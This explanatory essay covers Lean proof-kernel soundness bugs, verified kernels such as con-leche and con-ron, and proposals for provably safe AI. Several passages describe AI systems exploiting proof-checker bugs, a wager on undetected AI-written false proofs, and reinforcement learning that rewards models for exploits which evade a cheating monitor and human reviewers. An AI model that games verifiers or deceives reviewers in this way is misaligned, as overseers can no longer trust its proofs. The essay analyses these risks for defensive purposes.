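In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. He thinks Lean's design is wrong in two respects.

The first is storing proof terms at all. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed a programming language in which "theorem" can be a protected data type. Only the functions that carry out the rules of logic can produce a value of that type, so any theorem the program holds must have come from valid steps, and the proof doesn't need to be kept. Paulson compares Lean's approach to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case, the kernel let an error through and independent checking of the stored proof didn't catch it.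 Paulson also knew of no instance in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Paulson also objects to how much Lean's kernel contains. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel as basic rules, while Isabelle and its relatives construct them from a few axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake can't make the system inconsistent. Paulson admits that this work is "like breaking rocks" and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have had fewer such bugs, or Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light. Kumar, who published the Collatz file, is one of Candle's developers.

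De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, doesn't mention Paulson but can be read as a reply to him. The Collatz bug was reachable only through metaprogramming (code that constructs Lean terms directly), and some users had proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura called this misguided because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files by hand or alter memory, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations by itself, in its own process. Proof terms make that separation possible. Nanoda's success with the first batch of OpenAI's discoveries is close to the kind of case Paulson had not heard of, although catching known exploits is less impressive than catching a false proof that people believed.

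For AI-written proofs, de Moura has the stronger argument about proof terms, because a reader can check the exported file with a program of their choice, without running anything the AI wrote. Paulson's argument about the size of the kernel is strong, since the Collatz bug was in the kind of feature that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel. The Lean developers seem to partly agree with him. Breitner has built a checker, lean-inductive-models, that works towards translating inductive types into simpler ones, and it caught both exploits of the comparison error. Arthur Adjedj, another contributor, is working on simpler kernels.

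### Kernels with a proof of their own

In October 2026 the Lean FRO released `lake check`, a command that exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel. With `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. "Consistent" here means that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, the model assigns each type a set and each term a member of that set. `False` is assigned the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche can't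 accept one. This rules out mistakes in the kernel's own code, such as the Collatz bug, as a source of false theorems.

The argument assumes that the set theory used in the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. The assumption here is fairly standard. As Hales recounts, Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that a close relative of Lean's type theory can be translated into ordinary set theory with inaccessible cardinals, which are sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist.

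The other assumption looks circular because the official kernel checked the consistency proof, and bugs in that kernel prompted this work. But the proof could be wrong only if it exploited an undiscovered kernel bug. It is unlikely to have done so by accident, given how contrived the known exploits are. A deliberate exploit is harder to rule out because an AI wrote the proof, and the Lean FRO's standard is to treat an AI's proof as malicious until someone has reviewed it. Breitner's supervision reduces this concern. The Arena does too, because one of its test files is an export of con-leche that nanoda and most other checkers accept, so the official kernel is probably not the only one to have checked the proof.

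Con-leche, though verified, executed 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib, and it finished in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The Lean FRO's Arena, which converts instruction counts into time at a fixed rate, listed 17 minutes for con-leche, under 10 for con-ron and 34 for the official kernel in late November. But the consistency proof doesn't guarantee that con-leche can handle every valid proof, and in the Arena it gave no verdict on 6 of the 150.

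The proof covers the kernel's source code, but a computer runs compiled code, and an error in Lean's compiler or runtime could still produce a wrong answer. The memory counter bug in August was an error in the runtime. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another, which the security firm used to make Lean 4.33.1 show its blue check marks beside a nonsense proof of the theorem. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up strings, outside the kernel, and Lean 4.34 fixed it.

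Con-ron is meant to cover this gap. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A false proof could probably get past both kernels only if the Lean and Rust compilers or runtimes had matching faults, which de Moura considers very unlikely. He also expects the verification of lean4lean to be finished within months.

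Size is a harder problem, because the longest proofs are currently the hardest to recheck independently as well as the hardest for people to read. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million, and a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million. Some community members are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura acknowledges that the current method for external checkers does not scale to developments of this size. It would need a more compact export format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

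### A $256 bet

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods publicly bet $256 on whether these safeguards will be enough. One also has a background in cybersecurity, and the other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. The security specialist wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine and discuss it need 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong formal statement.

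The security specialist argues that AI companies are under commercial pressure to train models on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Security also has a long record of attacks that nobody had thought to rule out. Rowhammer, for example, changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows, and no proof about the software would have ruled it out.

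The metaprogrammer agrees that more soundness bugs will appear and that models will exploit them, but expects Lean programmers to recognize the exploits quickly. Exploits tend to be brittle. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean's internals has to call distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. The exported proof is also inert data, so investigators can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways without running the AI's code.

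These arguments are convincing for kernel exploits in files of moderate size. They are weaker for an exploit buried in tens of millions of lines, as the metaprogrammer concedes, and they barely apply to wrong statements, where there is no malformed object to find. The bet covers both, which favors the security specialist. The Collatz file is also an easy precedent for the defenders, because an unexplained disproof of a famous conjecture invites more suspicion than a false proof of something most mathematicians already believe would.

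Both bettors also worry that training could teach a model to cheat. A model that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof gets the same reward for an exploit as for real mathematics. An exploit that proves `False` also solves every problem in the training set, so repeating it earns more reward than any honest technique. If the developer adds a second model to look for cheating, training favors exploits that the second model misses. With enough training, this could produce a model practiced at deceiving reviewers, including human ones.

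For Lean, this is still a conjecture. The security specialist thought it was unclear whether OpenAI's models had found some of the summer's bugs while cheating in training, but the Lean FRO attributes the August discoveries to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search. The risk is easy to reduce. A developer can grade proofs with several up-to-date kernels and mix in statements known to be false. If Lean accepts a proof of a false statement, the developer has found an exploit and can withhold the reward.

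## What proposals for provably safe AI ask of Lean

Mathematicians use Lean to decide whether to believe a theorem. Some AI safety researchers want to use machine-checked proofs for the harder task of deciding whether an AI system may act. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests can reveal dangerous behavior but can't rule it out, because testers may miss a failure and a system may behave differently when it recognizes a test. For systems above some level of risk, they want developers to be required to provide a safety guarantee that others can check.

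### A guarantee in three parts

Guaranteed safe AI combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world behaves as modeled.

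The controller of a water tank is simple enough to write out in Lean:

```lean
theorem tank_safe (level rise : Nat)
    (model : rise ≤ 5) (controller : level ≤ 90) :
    level + rise ≤ 100 := by omega
```

The controller runs the pump only when the water is at 90 cm or less. The world model is the assumption that the pump adds at most 5 cm before the controller measures again. The specification is that the water never rises above 100 cm. `omega` finds the proof, since 90 + 5 is 95, and the kernel checks it. But Lean can't check whether the real pump adds 12 cm when a valve sticks, or whether the specification should also have required the water to be clean.

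Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees short of certainty. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and a formal proof is the case where that bound is zero within the model. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the short program that checks the proof. Lean's users rely on the same reasoning when they trust a proof found by `grind`.

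Doubts about the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. To reach 99.9% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million. The bound on ε has to come from measurements and engineering judgment, and a better proof assistant does not improve it.

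### Code that carries its own proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already proposed a stricter version, in which every program comes with a proof that it meets its specification and the hardware will not run a program without one. A DNA synthesizer, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. They divide the work into four steps, and Lean is useful for some of them.

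| Step | Who does it | What Lean contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the algorithm | AI | Little |
| Write the specification | People, with AI's help | A precise language, but no judgment on whether the requirement is the right one |
| Write the code | AI | A programming language, or a language to translate the code into |
| Prove that the code meets the specification | AI | Tactics to find the proof and a kernel to check it |

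Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. Gödel's completeness theorem states that any statement true in every model of a theory can be proved from that theory. Since a computer has finitely many states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is right for a fixed program on an idealized computer, where checking every state would itself be a proof. But that proof could be far too long for anyone to find, and real chips don't always behave like idealized ones. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. The proposed remedy is to formally verify the hardware too, including sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. Someone would then have to show that the physical chip behaves as its mathematical model says it should.

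Neither proposal is specific to Lean. Tegmark and Omohundro list it among other proof assistants. Their example of a simple checker is a 300-line Python program for Metamath, another proof system. Dalrymple and colleagues write about theorem provers in general.

### Britain's program changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a program that Dalrymple initially directed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would check what the AI proposed to do. ARIA hoped success would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

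Both aims have since shrunk. In November 2025 ARIA dropped an £18 million competition to develop specialized machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to tools for modeling and verification instead. In the program's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The program's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This is a serious problem for the original plan, because a gatekeeper can't restrain a model that anyone can download and run without it.

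The program now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is funding eight projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on Android devices. Each team works in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent red team to attack it, and one for review. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), says attacks are still necessary after a proof because the specification may be incomplete or the assumptions may fail in practice.

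Lean plays a small part in these plans. Ammann's thesis refers to proof assistants only in general, and the program is funding its own foundations, including languages that can describe software, physical motion and chance together, and a database for AI agents that accepts a theorem only with its proof. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, does cite Lean as evidence of progress in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to potential applicants in SoTA Letters. The call for proposals listed Lean's kernel among those that still lacked a fully verified version fast enough for practical use. It also warned that AI would search proof checkers for flaws. Two months later, the Collatz "disproof" exposed one in Lean. Con-leche, the verified kernel released in October, provides much of what ARIA asked for.

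### Software that AI can't easily break

Lean is much closer to practical use in ordinary software. In *CSLib*, the white paper for Lean's computer science library, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has made verification urgent because it helps attackers find weaknesses in existing code and writes a growing share of new code, which may contain weaknesses of its own. Finding and patching flaws one at a time helps, but attackers can exploit a flaw after it is discovered and before the patch is installed. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone runs the code.

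The obstacle has been the amount of labor that verification takes. The best-known example is seL4, a formally verified kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to Lean's kernel). A drone running it withstood six weeks of attacks by an expert team. According to ARIA, verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or less than two lines per person per working day. Barrett and colleagues put the specification and proof at 480,000 lines, roughly 50 for every line of code.

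They hope to cut this cost by letting developers reuse verified components and by having AI write the proofs. As part of the plan, tools would translate Rust or C++ into Boole, an intermediate language meant to read like pseudocode, and then generate the statements that must be true for the code to meet its specification. For example, one statement about a loop is that a chosen property holds before the first pass, and another is that each pass preserves it. People or AI systems would then prove these statements in Lean. Barrett and colleagues have a prototype that generates the statements, but automatic translation at scale is still a goal.

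A 2025 benchmark cited by ARIA gave general language models 12,504 specifications to turn into code with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, on 44% in a verification system for Rust, and on 27% in Lean. Models have improved greatly since then, so the percentages are out of date. But the benchmark did not test whether models can write the specifications, which are easy to get wrong.

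For example, the specification of a sorting program in *CSLib* requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the items of the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, with a valid proof. *CSLib* also includes a theorem about how many comparisons the program makes, but the count includes only operations the programmer has marked by hand. Barrett and colleagues warn that a user could mark them wrongly.

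### From Rust code to a proof

Verification can also start from code that people already run. Aeneas, the tool that Breitner used for the con-ron kernel, translates Rust into Lean. Here is a Rust function that finds the midpoint of two numbers:

```rust
fn midpoint(a: u32, b: u32) -> u32 {
    (a + b) / 2
}
```

A `u32` is a whole number below 2³², or about 4.29 billion. Aeneas turns such a function into a Lean function that returns either a result or an error. In simplified form, with ordinary natural numbers and an explicit limit, the translation looks like this:

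```lean
def midpoint (a b : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if a + b < 2 ^ 32 then some ((a + b) / 2) else none
```

Here `none` represents the failure when the sum is too big to store. Suppose an engineer specifies that the function returns the midpoint of any two `u32` numbers. Nobody can prove this, because it is false. If a and b are both 3 billion, their midpoint fits but their sum, 6 billion, does not. Trying to prove the specification would expose this bug, which tests with small numbers would miss.

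One way out is to add an assumption:

```lean
theorem midpoint_spec (a b : Nat) (h : a + b < 2 ^ 32) :
    midpoint a b = some ((a + b) / 2) := by
  unfold midpoint
  rw [if_pos h]
```

The proof now succeeds, but every program that calls `midpoint` has to make sure that the sum is small enough. When a is the smaller number, a better fix is to compute a + (b − a)/2, which never exceeds the limit.

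Microsoft is using Lean to verify SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. Engineers rewrite the algorithms in Rust, use Aeneas to translate them into Lean, and prove that the translation matches a Lean version of the published standard. Cryptography suits this approach because the standard defines the correct output exactly, so the engineers don't have to invent the specification.

Amazon took a different route with Cedar, a language for rules about who may access which data. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of that model, but customers run separate Rust code. Amazon checks whether the two agree by feeding both large numbers of random inputs and comparing the answers. The engineers reported in 2024 that work on the proofs had uncovered four bugs and testing another 21. This approach lets them write fast, conventional Rust, but a difference between the model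 and the Rust code can go unnoticed if no test triggers it. SymCrypt's proofs apply to a translation of the code itself, so relying on them mainly requires trusting Aeneas, the Rust compiler, and the hardware.

### What the lean-zip proofs left out

The compression library lean-zip was a more direct test of what such proofs are worth. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean as a new version of zlib, which is built into almost every computer. They proved that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

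decompress(compress(data)) = data.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that the attacker would not know the code was verified and give up early, and then put a Claude agent to work. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, a remarkable result for a type of software with a long history of such errors.

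They did find two problems elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP archives had no theorems. The header in a 156-byte file could list several exabytes of data, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

The other problem was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but it kept the total in a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. When a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total was 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stored as 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes for a read of up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and the data could overwrite whatever came next in memory. This is the same kind of mistake as in `midpoint`, but it was in code that nobody had verified. As of April 2026, it affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was pending.

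The proofs held, but the main theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker can send any file. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. Lean-zip has other theorems about the compression format, but someone had to think of each one.

Even perfectly verified software would not stop most of the damage from cyberattacks. ARIA cites an estimate that only 30–40% of their cost comes from attacks that don't rely on phishing, other manipulation of people, or compromised suppliers.

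### From verified software to safe AI

A compression library has a correct output for every valid file, but nobody has written a formal definition of "harm" that would supply a comparable standard for a chatbot that gives medical or financial advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could forbid advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use something measurable in place of harm, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure and still hurt people. For instance, a care robot that must keep recorded injuries low could discourage patients from reporting injuries.

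Proponents suggest starting with narrower requirements, such as that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain listed pathogens. AI could also help people write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. That is true, but a mistake in that statement may matter more when there is a proof that the system satisfies it. Regulators could reasonably treat a system with a mathematical guarantee as safer than one that has only passed tests, even if the guarantee didn't cover an important danger.

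Another objection concerns physical effects. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety that the most worrying threats involve systems, such as the human body, that are too complex to model well enough for proof. Proponents accept part of this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They would fill such gaps with data and cautious assumptions. Where people are unpredictable, modelers can allow for a range of possible behaviors and require the system to be safe under all of them. But a self-driving car that had to avoid a collision whatever nearby pedestrians did could hardly drive down a busy street.

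Dalrymple and colleagues also reason that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI with a harmful plan needs to predict only what that plan will do, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do. They point out, more convincingly, that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. For example, anyone who reads the tank theorem can see that it assumes `rise ≤ 5` and can measure the pump to check.

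Another reason large neural networks are hard to verify is that their behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, and no programmer wrote down how those numbers produce an answer. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect that the powerful systems people deploy with proofs will generally not be neural networks. Instead, a network would learn a task, and AI tools would then extract its method as ordinary code that can be verified. They expect no loss of performance, but this depends on whether everything a language model has learned can be written as code simple enough to verify.

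TorchLean, a framework from 2026, defines neural networks precisely in Lean, including the rounding in computer arithmetic, and checks limits on their outputs. Suppose one unit of a network computes 2x − y, where x is between 0.9 and 1.1 and y is between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible output is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the largest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. Repeating this calculation through every layer gives a range for the network's final output. If the whole range corresponds to "stop sign", no change to the image within the chosen limits can change that classification.

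The ranges can become too wide to be useful. If x lies in a range 0.2 wide, x − x is still always 0, but a method that treats the two copies of x as unrelated gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, though better methods reduce it by tracking some of the relationships between values. TorchLean demonstrates its approach on image classifiers, networks that approximate solutions to physics equations, and simple controllers, but does not verify a large language model. Limits on such a model's numerical outputs would not show whether the text it writes is harmful.

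For now, proof is more practical for verifying the software around the model. ARIA describes a design in which every message and tool request must pass through a series of checks, with a proof that no route bypasses them. The proof would not show that the checks make good decisions. In another of its designs, an AI agent can open a file or use a network connection only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. The proof shows that even a hostile agent can't exceed the access it has. People can write this specification without defining harm, because it covers only tokens and what they unlock. But an agent with permission to send email could still use it to deceive someone.
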